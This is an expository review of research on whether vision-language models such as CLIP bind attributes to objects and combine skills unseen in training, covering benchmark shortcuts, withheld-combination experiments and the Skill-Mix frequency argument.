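Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026), in *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, split the ability into two tests. A model recognises concepts if every colour and shape in the scene is more similar to the picture than any colour or shape that isn't there. It recognises objects if every object in the scene, such as a red cube, is more similar to the picture than any absent combination, such as a blue cube. Binding requires both. A model that represents a scene by adding up one vector u for each concept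 can pass only the first test, because the order of addition makes no difference:

u(red) + u(cube) + u(blue) + u(ball) = u(blue) + u(cube) + u(red) + u(ball).

CLIP comes fairly close to this. In pictures of two objects, sums of concept vectors reproduced 71% of the variation in its image embeddings, and sums of vectors for whole objects reproduced 84%. The embeddings therefore hold some information about which concepts belong to the same object, and a simple classifier trained on them identified the objects with 96% accuracy. The text encoder also holds such information, but the two encoders represent it differently.

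To find the reason, the researchers trained small networks to predict CLIP's embeddings from a list of the concepts in each object, then tested them on objects left out of that training. The predicted embeddings usually contained the right concepts (over 80% accuracy with enough training), but for CLIP's image encoder they never identified the right objects more than 20% of the time. CLIP seems to have learned each coloured shape more or less separately, rather than a general rule for combining a colour with a shape. Uselis and colleagues think this is why its binding doesn't extend to new combinations. Similar models that they trained from scratch did bind unseen combinations after enough varied examples, so they don't consider CLIP's failure a limit of the method.

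Attributes cause much less trouble when an image contains only one object, because the model can't attach the attribute to the wrong one. *Does CLIP Bind Concepts?* (2022) reports that CLIP handled single phrases such as "red cube" well but did no better than chance in settings that required binding. *Deciphering the Role of Representation Disentanglement* (Abbasi, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah) tested about 21,000 pairs not found in public training sets, such as a straw bathtub and a fluffy warplane. Some CLIP models, including those trained on LAION data, did well at picking the right pair from all 21,000.

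Peng, Uselis and colleagues directly compared seen and unseen bindings in *CLIP Models Generalize Less Than Compositional Benchmarks Suggest*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. They made a synthetic dataset with known groups of fully seen, partly unseen and fully unseen bindings. Across nine CLIP backbones (versions with different underlying networks), accuracy was highest for fully seen bindings, lower for partly unseen ones and lowest for fully unseen ones.

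This is compatible with the finding that CLIP does about as well on unseen pairs of objects as on seen ones, because a model can detect a cat and a piano separately without identifying which of them is black. Wiedemer and colleagues expected that binding with several objects might be harder to predict from frequencies. CLIP can recognise a new pair of objects and still fail to match attributes to them, so anyone claiming that it "generalises to new combinations" needs to specify what the model had to do with the parts.

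### High scores without binding

Peng and colleagues also examined ARO VG-A, a widely used test that forms the attribution part of the ARO benchmark. According to *The Role of Linguistic Priors in Measuring Compositional Generalization of Vision-Language Models* (2023), each item has a picture, its true caption and a second caption with the attributes swapped. The model has to choose the true caption, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

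The swap often produces an unusual caption. If the true caption mentions green grass and a striped zebra, the false one mentions striped grass and a green zebra. A model trained on many captions can reject the false one because its phrases are rare or absent in its training data, whatever the picture shows.

To measure how often familiarity could help, Peng and colleagues checked which bindings also occur in COCO's data. The true captions overlapped with COCO in 79.8% of cases and the swapped captions in 41.8%. If we treat overlap as a yes-or-no property of a caption, it is easy to work out how far this alone could take a model. A rule that picks the overlapping caption, and guesses when both or neither overlap, would be right

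50% + (79.8% − 41.8%) / 2 = 69%

of the time without using the picture. A real model might do better still, because familiarity comes in degrees.

The shortcut disappears if researchers keep only items in which all the bindings overlap with COCO or none do. When Peng and colleagues did this, the ranking of the models changed, so some of the methods that led on the full benchmark must have owed part of their lead to familiar captions. Only 1.2% of the items have no overlap and so test unseen bindings. ARO's four parts have 58,685 items in total, so this group can have no more than about 700, and models with similar scores could easily change places by chance. Scores also fell from seen to unseen bindings on two other benchmarks, BiVLC and VisMin, though with more noise.

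COCO is worth checking because developers often use it to improve CLIP. *Half-Truths Break Similarity-Based Retrieval* (2026) compares CLIP variants on a range of compositional benchmarks. The best variants had all been trained further on COCO and averaged 56% to 58%, against 52% for the original CLIP. Several of the benchmarks, including ARO, use pictures from COCO or from Visual Genome, another public collection, so the comparison can't show whether the extra training improved composition in general or adapted the models to these sources.

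Familiar bindings are only one possible shortcut. In *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar*, Udandarao, Cherti and colleagues (2025) examined 17 compositional benchmarks and tried to solve some of them with models that received the captions but no pictures. The models chose whichever caption was more probable as text. These are their best average scores beside those of OpenAI's CLIP, which received the pictures too. All figures are percentages, and guessing gives 50%.

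| Benchmark | CLIP | Best model without pictures |
|---|---|---|
| SugarCREPE | 72.9 | 82.4 |
| VL-CheckList | 71.6 | 79.2 |
| VALSE | 64.0 | 65.4 |

Some of the wrong captions are absurd, such as ARO's "The park is playing in the boy" for a picture of a boy playing in a park. Others are merely longer. In one part of SugarCREPE, the wrong caption is the right one with an attribute added. Every added word lowers a sentence's total probability, and a language model that compared total probabilities got 93.6% of these items right. Dividing by the number of words or word parts lowered its accuracy to 51.6%, so nearly all of its success had come from length.

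These results don't show that CLIP relied on such shortcuts. It scored only 68.2% on the items with an added attribute, far below the language model. Where the wrong caption named a different object, it scored 90.9%, well above any model that didn't see the pictures. But the results do make improvements harder to interpret. Udandarao and colleagues gave a text-only model extra training on COCO captions, and its SugarCREPE score rose from 78.8% to 82.3%. The same training slightly lowered its score on VL-CheckList, which doesn't draw on COCO. A developer who saw a similar rise on SugarCREPE after training CLIP on COCO might take it for better binding.

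Items that can be answered without the image are difficult to filter out. SugarCREPE used language models to remove captions that gave away the answer. The grammar model it used for this does little better than chance on the remaining items, but another text-only model scores 79.5%.

A better remedy is to use two pictures and two captions and give credit only if the model matches all of them correctly. A model that doesn't use the pictures scores the same caption higher for both, so it gets at least one wrong. The variants compared in *Half-Truths* scored only 20% to 33% on the Winoground benchmark by this kind of measure.

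### What the counts can miss

The counts are only as accurate as the object detection. Wiedemer and colleagues required each object to be in both the caption and the picture, but people rarely list everything in a photograph. A picture of a cat on a piano with the caption "my cat" is counted as showing only a cat. If the procedure has a 30% chance of recognising a certain pair in each training example that shows it, and there are five such examples, it will miss all five with probability 0.7⁵, or 17%, and count the pair as unseen. Any seen pairs misclassified this way will tend to raise the model's accuracy on the unseen group, so the real drop in accuracy for unseen combinations may be larger than the study found.

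An item with many objects can count as unseen even when the model has trained on every pair of them, as with the picture of the cat, the piano and the umbrella. This probably helps to explain why 89% to 98% of the items in the picture-to-caption test were unseen, since most photographs contain several background objects and few training examples will match the full list.

Abbasi and colleagues used a stricter check. They started with 140,000 adjective-noun pairs and rejected any pair whose two words appeared in the same training caption, even if the adjective described something else. They then searched the training images for close matches and had people examine the results. This method discards many pairs that were new, but the 21,000 that remained are much less likely to include one the model had seen. They couldn't search OpenAI's private data, so the pairs are only probably new to OpenAI's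 own CLIP.

COCO is a reasonable stand-in for the extra training that many CLIP variants received, but it contains a tiny fraction of the data any of them were pretrained on. A binding missing from COCO may occur thousands of times in LAION-400M. It is also likely to be rarer on the web than the bindings COCO includes, so a lower score on it may reflect rarity rather than complete absence. Peng and colleagues' synthetic test doesn't have this problem, so it is better evidence.

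Skills such as solving equations are much harder to count than objects. A program can find a cat in a picture, but a caption such as "algebra homework" doesn't show whether the example trains a model to solve equations. Someone would have to label every example by skill, and the count would depend on the labels they chose.

Even a very accurate labelling program would make some mistakes, so a combination that never appears in the training data could still have a count above zero. If the program wrongly reported "reading plus algebra" for one image in a thousand, it would produce about 17,000 false hits in a collection the size of FineVision, and people would have to check them to find out whether any were real. Researchers can avoid this search by building the training set themselves and leaving the combination out. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*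 (2025) did this for CLIP with combinations of object type and picture style, and found that the model had a weak ability to combine them.

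## Untrained tasks in LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave, and experiments that withhold a combination

Developers sometimes report that their model can do a task that was missing from its training data. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe such a case in *LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave*, which presents a model that accepts videos, 3D scenes and several images at once. They had trained it to write Twitter posts about groups of images and to answer questions about videos, but not to write posts about videos. The model still wrote a post about a video, and they think it "probably" did so by combining the two tasks it had been trained on.

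### A Twitter post about a video

The evidence is one example that the developers selected. Given a video of a street, the model wrote a post about cherry blossoms, snow-covered trees and market stalls, with three hashtags. The developers report no score for this task, so readers can't tell how often the model writes such posts or how often the posts match the video.

The task also closely resembles one the model was trained on. The model receives a video as a series of still frames, in the same format as a group of separate pictures, so writing a post about a video amounts to writing a post about several pictures that show successive moments. The training on video questions may therefore have contributed little.

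The ability may also come from the 15,000 detailed video descriptions in the training data, which the developers leave out of their explanation. The model is built on Qwen 1.5, a language model that was probably trained on many social media posts, so it could have turned a description into a post without any training on posts about pictures. The 240,000 video questions from the same source as the descriptions might also include a few requests for posts or captions, which a text search would find.

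Li and colleagues had the means to test their explanation, because they trained versions of the model on different mixtures of data. On NExT-QA, a video question-answering test, a version trained on video data alone scored 42.6, and one also trained on groups of images scored 77.7. On a test of detailed video description, the same change raised the score only from 3.46 to 3.50. Training on images can evidently help a lot with one video task and very little with another, so we can't assume that it produced the posts.

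### Different meanings of "emerging"

The LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave developers call writing posts about videos an "emerging" capability, meaning one that the model shows in use without having been trained for it. Deng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging Properties in Unified Multimodal Pretraining*, use the word for abilities that are absent early in training and present later. Their model BAGEL interprets and generates images. During pretraining, basic understanding and image generation levelled off first, complex editing appeared next, and benefits from long-context reasoning came last. Deng and colleagues suggest that previously independent skills were starting to work together.

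An ability can also appear late because it is difficult or because examples of it are rare. Deng and colleagues write that their training data, which mixes text with images and video, inherently includes image manipulation. Editing could therefore emerge in their sense even though the data included examples of it from the start. A model trained on a million photographed equations might fail at them for months and then improve quickly. A graph of that improvement would not show whether the combination was new.

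### How to test such a claim

If the model wrote the video post by combining two tasks it was trained on, removing either task from training should make such posts worse. To test this, the developers could train four models that differ only in whether their training included posts about pictures and whether it included questions about videos. They would replace any removed data with other data, so that all four models trained on the same amount. Graders who didn't know which model wrote which post would score posts about several hundred new videos. The table shows two invented outcomes, as percentages of good posts.

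| Training includes | Both tasks needed | Picture posts enough |
|---|---|---|
| Neither task | 10 | 10 |
| Video questions only | 15 | 12 |
| Picture posts only | 15 | 58 |
| Both tasks | 60 | 60 |

The model trained on both tasks scores 60% in each case, which is all that a test of the finished model could show. What distinguishes the cases is the interaction, the extra benefit of having both tasks:

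interaction = both − picture posts only − video questions only + neither.

The interaction is 60 − 15 − 15 + 10 = 40 points in the first case and 60 − 58 − 12 + 10 = 0 in the second. Only the first result supports the developers' explanation. Training a fifth model on posts about videos would show how much better direct training does.

For photographed equations, the simplest version of the experiment needs two models. Both train on transcribing printed text and solving typed equations, but only one also trains on solving equations in pictures. They cannot be matched perfectly, because each pictured equation gives practice in both reading and algebra. If both models train on the same number of examples, the one that sees pictured equations gets more practice in these skills, and equalizing the practice means giving it fewer examples. Running the comparison both ways would show whether this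 matters.

### Withholding colours, shapes and instructions

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, trained image classifiers from scratch, so they knew every combination in the data. They arranged the values of two properties, such as colour and shape, in an n × n grid and trained on k combinations for each value. With three colours, three shapes and k = 2, the network trains on six combinations and is tested on the other three. It must name both properties of a single object.

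In this small grid, the networks were nearly perfect on combinations from training and much worse on the others. Accuracy at naming digits fell by about 78% when the digits appeared in new colours. In another experiment, with four times as much data showing the same combinations, accuracy still dropped by 60% to 80% on unseen ones.

But that second experiment used k = 1, which is an extreme case. If every red object in training is a cube and every cube is red, no number of pictures can show whether "cube" refers to the shape or the colour. The result shows that repetition can't replace missing information, but a test with k = 2 or more would be more informative about the value of extra data.

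Greater variety helped much more. With up to 10% of the possible combinations in training, accuracy on the rest was no better than chance. Between 25% and 75%, it reached 60% to 80%, and above that it passed 90% on most datasets. At that point the networks represented an object roughly as the sum of a vector for its colour and one for its shape. Such a network can work out a new combination from familiar ones:

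u(blue cube) = u(red cube) − u(red ball) + u(blue ball).

Uselis and colleagues prove that if the sums are exact and the vectors sufficiently independent, two combinations per value are enough to classify all the others. The proof covers one object at a time. When a picture contains two objects, the same kind of sum does not record which colour belongs to which shape, as the work on CLIP showed.

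Ito, Dan and colleagues (2024), in *On the Generalization Capacity of Neural Networks during Generic Multimodal Reasoning*, withheld some pairs of instructions and objects from training. A network might learn to say whether a blue "a" is present and where a red "b" is, then be tested on whether a red "b" is present. All six types of network scored above 78% on the withheld pairs (chance was 33%), and the two that used cross-attention to link instruction and scene scored above 97%. When the researchers joined several instructions with "if" and "else" in new ways, the best score was 65.7%. Every network scored at or below chance on chains longer than any in training. The scenes were lists of symbols instead of pixels, so these scores don't reflect any difficulty with interpreting images.

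Pearson, Wray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalisation in VLMs and Diffusion Models*, fine-tuned existing models on pictures of coloured 3D shapes and withheld some combinations. They compared CLIP with ViLT, which processes the picture and the words together in one network, and with Diffusion Classifier, which uses an image generator to choose between captions. In the harder tests, each model chose from five labels, so guessing would give 20% accuracy. Some of the labels swapped colours or positions. The table gives percentage accuracy after fine-tuning.

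| Test | Combinations | CLIP | ViLT | Diffusion Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and shape, one object | Seen | 95.59 | 94.71 | 97.16 |
| | Unseen | 91.21 | 77.18 | 99.47 |
| Colour and shape, two objects | Seen | 75.43 | 99.86 | 51.86 |
| | Unseen | 23.38 | 83.46 | 72.97 |
| Left or right | Seen | 72.22 | – | 34.72 |
| | Unseen | 34.75 | 25.50 | 38.25 |

The dash replaces a figure that looks like a copying error, since the printed row for ViLT partly repeats results from before fine-tuning.

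After fine-tuning, CLIP scored 80.15% on unseen combinations of two objects when all three candidate labels were absent from the fine-tuning data, but only 23.38% when the options included familiar and swapped labels. It had scored 34.27% on this harder test before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning probably biased CLIP toward familiar labels, since it could handle swapped labels when the correct label was familiar.

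With two objects, Diffusion Classifier did better on unseen combinations than on seen ones. Fine-tuning on a combination is unlikely to make it harder, so the withheld pairs were probably already easier for this model. The gap between seen and unseen pairs therefore mixes the effect of training with the difficulty of the pairs. A second version, fine-tuned on all the pairs, would help separate the two by showing how difficult each pair is. The pairs were also withheld only from fine-tuning, and CLIP's original training data could easily include pairs such as red cubes.

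Even fine-tuning data can accidentally expose a model to a withheld combination. Pearson and colleagues trained CLIP only on correct labels, to match how they fine-tuned the image generator. It did better on unseen combinations than CLIP had in an earlier experiment, *Does CLIP Bind Concepts?*, which also used wrong labels in training. They suspect that the wrong labels caused the difference. Some of those labels were correct answers in the test, so CLIP may have learned to avoid them.

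Results from a single training run can also mislead. Across three runs, CLIP's accuracy on unseen left-right combinations had a standard deviation of 16 points. *Same Scene, Different Task* (2026) uses a similar design for robots, whose demonstrations cover every skill but only some sequences of picking, placing and pressing. It reports averages over three evaluations of one trained model, which would not reveal variation between training runs.

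### Skills trained apart and tested together

Naming a colour and a shape is much simpler than solving a problem in a picture. In *Unveiling the Compositional Ability Gap in Vision-Language Reasoning Model*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), who are not the LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave developers, tested a task closer to such problem-solving. They trained two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL to add up the areas of labelled shapes and to find the shape nearest to a target on a grid, with 4,000 examples of each task. In the test, from the ComPABench benchmark, the models had to find the combined area of the target and its nearest neighbour.

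The researchers ran the experiment once with typed descriptions and once with pictures. They compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions. The table gives percentage accuracy on 500 combined questions.

| Training on the separate skills | Text, 3B | Text, 7B | Pictures, 3B | Pictures, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.4 | 46.4 | 5.8 | 13.0 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.6 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 7.2 |
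| Reinforcement learning | 93.0 | 81.2 | 17.4 | 31.2 |
| Reinforcement learning with descriptions and step rewards | – | – | 28.6 | 52.8 |

The models could already answer nearly half the typed questions before this training, so their later success does not show that they first combined the skills then. Supervised fine-tuning made them excellent at each typed task but almost destroyed their ability to do both. They may have learned to produce one of two fixed kinds of solution. A model that fails at a combination after such training may therefore have lost an ability it had before.

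With pictures, the 7B model scored 74.6% on areas and 83.2% on positions after reinforcement learning. If the steps were independent, it would have answered about 62% of the combined questions correctly (0.746 × 0.832), twice its actual 31.2%. Its score rose to 52.8% when it had to describe the picture first and was also rewarded for correct intermediate steps. Rewarding the steps alone gave 39.6%, and requiring descriptions alone gave 28.0%.

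Part of the remaining shortfall could come from differences in the images. The combined questions used larger images than either separate task, and the area task had no grid. Li and colleagues also did not train a model on the combined questions, so nobody knows whether 52.8% is far from what direct training would achieve.

They did compare models trained with and without pictures when testing whether reasoning learned from text carries over to pictures. After reinforcement learning on text questions, the 3B model correctly answered 82% of grid questions in text but only 6.2% of the same kind of question in pictures. Training on pictures clearly helped with this task. A copy trained on the pictures scored 49.6%, and one trained on text and then pictures scored 64.4%, though it had more training.

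This resembles the photographed equation, but it still doesn't isolate the combination, because the pictured questions taught the model both to locate shapes on a grid and to reason about their positions. A third copy could be trained on typed distance problems and on pictured questions such as "Which square is the red triangle in?", but never on a distance problem in a picture. If it scored close to 49.6%, the model could combine the two skills without training on the combination. If it scored close to 6.2% despite locating the shapes well, it would lack only the ability to combine them.

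*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) compares separate and combined training, though only for text. It uses reinforcement learning to train one copy of each base model on individual data-structure operations and another copy on tasks that combine them. It concludes that learning the individual operations is not enough to learn how to compose them.

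A model may also learn a general ability to combine skills. In *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?*, Zhao, Kaur and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned LLaMA-2-13B, a text model, to write short passages that display skills such as metaphor or logical inference. Every skill appeared alone in the training texts, but only literary and rhetorical skills appeared in combination. They then tested the model on combinations of three other skills, from areas such as logic and common sense.

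The model succeeded on 4% of these combinations before fine-tuning and 5% after fine-tuning on single skills. It reached 25% when training included pairs of literary and rhetorical skills, and 37% when it also included triples. Fine-tuning on single skills raised the model's success with one skill at a time from 46% to 87%, so weak individual skills can't explain why it stayed at 5% on the combinations.

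In a separate comparison, the model did better after training on 8,000 texts, about 2,000 of which combined three skills, than after training on 10,000 texts with at most two skills. The result therefore can't be explained by more data either. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model had learned a more general ability to combine skills.

If multimodal models learn in the same way, a model might solve photographed equations because it was trained to combine reading with chemistry or geography. A search of its training data for pictured equations would find nothing, but the ability would still depend on training in combinations. To rule this out, researchers would have to withhold a whole family of tasks, such as all those that require calculating or inferring something from text in a picture.

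### Testing the language model before it trained on images

Claims about multimodal training also need a comparison with the text model the developers started from. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, made this comparison for typed questions about space. They measured the average difference between a model's internal states for text and for images, then removed that difference from the model's internal states while it answered typed questions. If accuracy falls mainly on spatial questions, the model was using the removed component to reason about space.

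Removing this direction lowered accuracy on a navigation task by 27.2 points in Chameleon-7B, which takes text and images, but by only 2.0 points in LLaMA-7B, a text model with a matching design. Zhang and colleagues conclude that multimodal training introduced this way of reasoning.

The Qwen models gave a different result. When the researchers removed Qwen2.5-VL's direction from the text-only Qwen2.5-7B, scores on spatial tasks fell 18.5 points more than scores on logical ones. The text model already relied on a similar direction, and multimodal training had strengthened it. The study uses "emergent" for structure that multimodal training either introduced or strengthened, and the term does not mean that the model gained a new ability.

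The Qwen comparison is more reliable because Qwen2.5-VL was built from Qwen2.5. Chameleon was trained on text and images together from the start, so LLaMA-7B is not an earlier version of it. The same direction could correspond to nothing in LLaMA even if LLaMA had an equivalent structure elsewhere. A large effect in a text model is therefore good evidence that it had the structure before training on images, but no effect is weaker evidence that it didn't.

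The developers could run a simpler control of this kind for the Twitter post. They could give Qwen 1.5 a typed description of the video and ask for a post, which would show whether the language model could already write one. They could also give the frames to the single-image model they started from. If that model wrote equally good posts, the ability would not have come from the later training on groups of images and videos.

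### Sampling from too many combinations to have seen

Outsiders cannot withhold anything from a finished model, but they can test it on combinations that are unlikely to be in its training data. Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Skill-Mix*, did this for text. Their program picks several language skills and a topic at random and asks for a short passage that uses them all, for instance two sentences about sewing that contain a metaphor, a red herring and a logical inference. With 100 skills taken five at a time, there are

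100! / (5! × 95!) = 75,287,520

possible sets. Adding a choice of 100 topics gives more than 7.5 billion tasks.

Whether most of the sets are new depends on how often each skill occurs, as well as on the number of sets. Suppose the training data contains 50 billion sentences, the upper estimate that Yu and colleagues use. If five skills each occur in a tenth of the sentences, independently of one another, all five will occur together in about 500,000 sentences. If each occurs in one sentence in 200, the expected number of sentences with all five is 0.16. A model that succeeds mainly on sets of common skills may therefore have been trained on those sets, even if most of the 75 million are new.

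The researchers therefore removed 17 skills that occurred in at least 5% of a large public collection of text. With five skills, GPT-4's share of perfect answers fell from 24% to 12%, so its earlier success had depended partly on common skills. The remaining skills had an average frequency of at most 0.0144, and the topics at most 0.0022. For a given topic and set of five skills, the expected number of examples in the training data is then at most

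0.0144⁵ × 0.0022 × (5 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 0.07.

At most about 7% of the tasks should therefore have an example in the training data. Even if GPT-4 had succeeded on all of those, they could account for only 7 of the 12 percentage points, so at least two-fifths of its successes would be new combinations. This result depends on including the topic, because without it the formula gives about 31 examples for an average set of five skills.

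The guarantee for five skills fails if the skills occur together just 1.7 times as often as chance predicts, or if the training data is 1.7 times as large as assumed. Skills probably do cluster, since a writer who uses one rhetorical device is likely to use others, and the researchers confirmed independence only for pairs. GPT-4's training data is also not public. The argument is much safer with six skills, where GPT-4 still wrote perfect answers 8% of the time and the expected number of examples is about 0.001, so the estimate could be 80 times too low before the guarantee failed.

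By the same formula, however, a single pair of common skills, each with a frequency of 0.0144, would occur together in about ten million of the 50 billion sentences. Reading and arithmetic are an obvious pair to train, and developers deliberately make examples that combine them, so there is no reason to expect the pair to be missing from the training data. A visual version of Skill-Mix, which Yu and colleagues left for later work, could test random mixtures of handwriting, charts, unit conversion, map reading and other skills. Success would be evidence that a model can combine skills in general, but it would not show how the model learned to solve photographed equations.

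### From small models to large ones

Most of the models in these experiments are much smaller than the strongest systems of 2026, and size can change the result. On the harder version of Skill-Mix, LLaMA-2-70B wrote no perfect answers with three skills, while 66% of GPT-4's answers were perfect. Testing only the smaller model would have suggested that language models could not do the task. In ComPABench, after ordinary reinforcement learning, the larger Qwen model did better with pictures but worse with text than the smaller one, so greater size can help or hurt.

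General trends seem to carry over better than exact scores. Uselis and colleagues repeated their test using features from pretrained models, including CLIP. These did better on withheld combinations than networks trained from scratch, but they still made mistakes and still improved when the classifier trained on more varied combinations. Ito and colleagues found that adding layers helped with new combinations of instructions but not with longer chains. Their largest network had only four layers, however, so this result is weak evidence about whether a modern model would fail on the longer chains.

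Pretrained models may also have been trained on the withheld combinations before the experiment began, so researchers again can't be sure whether the models combined skills or learned the combination directly. Researchers have to choose between small models with a fully known training history and larger ones for which it is only partly known. Fine-tuning a larger model, as in the experiments with Llama 3.2, shows the effect of the extra training but not what the model learned earlier.

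An intermediate option is to train a series of models from open data, at perhaps 1, 3 and 10 billion parameters, with and without the combination. If the gap between the two versions shrinks steadily as the models grow, larger models probably depend less on direct practice. If it stays the same, that is more reason to suspect that a large model's skill with photographed equations came from training on them. For a clean comparison, researchers would have to remove pictured calculations from every stage of training, including charts and receipts with worked answers, and train the language model and image encoder on data they could search.
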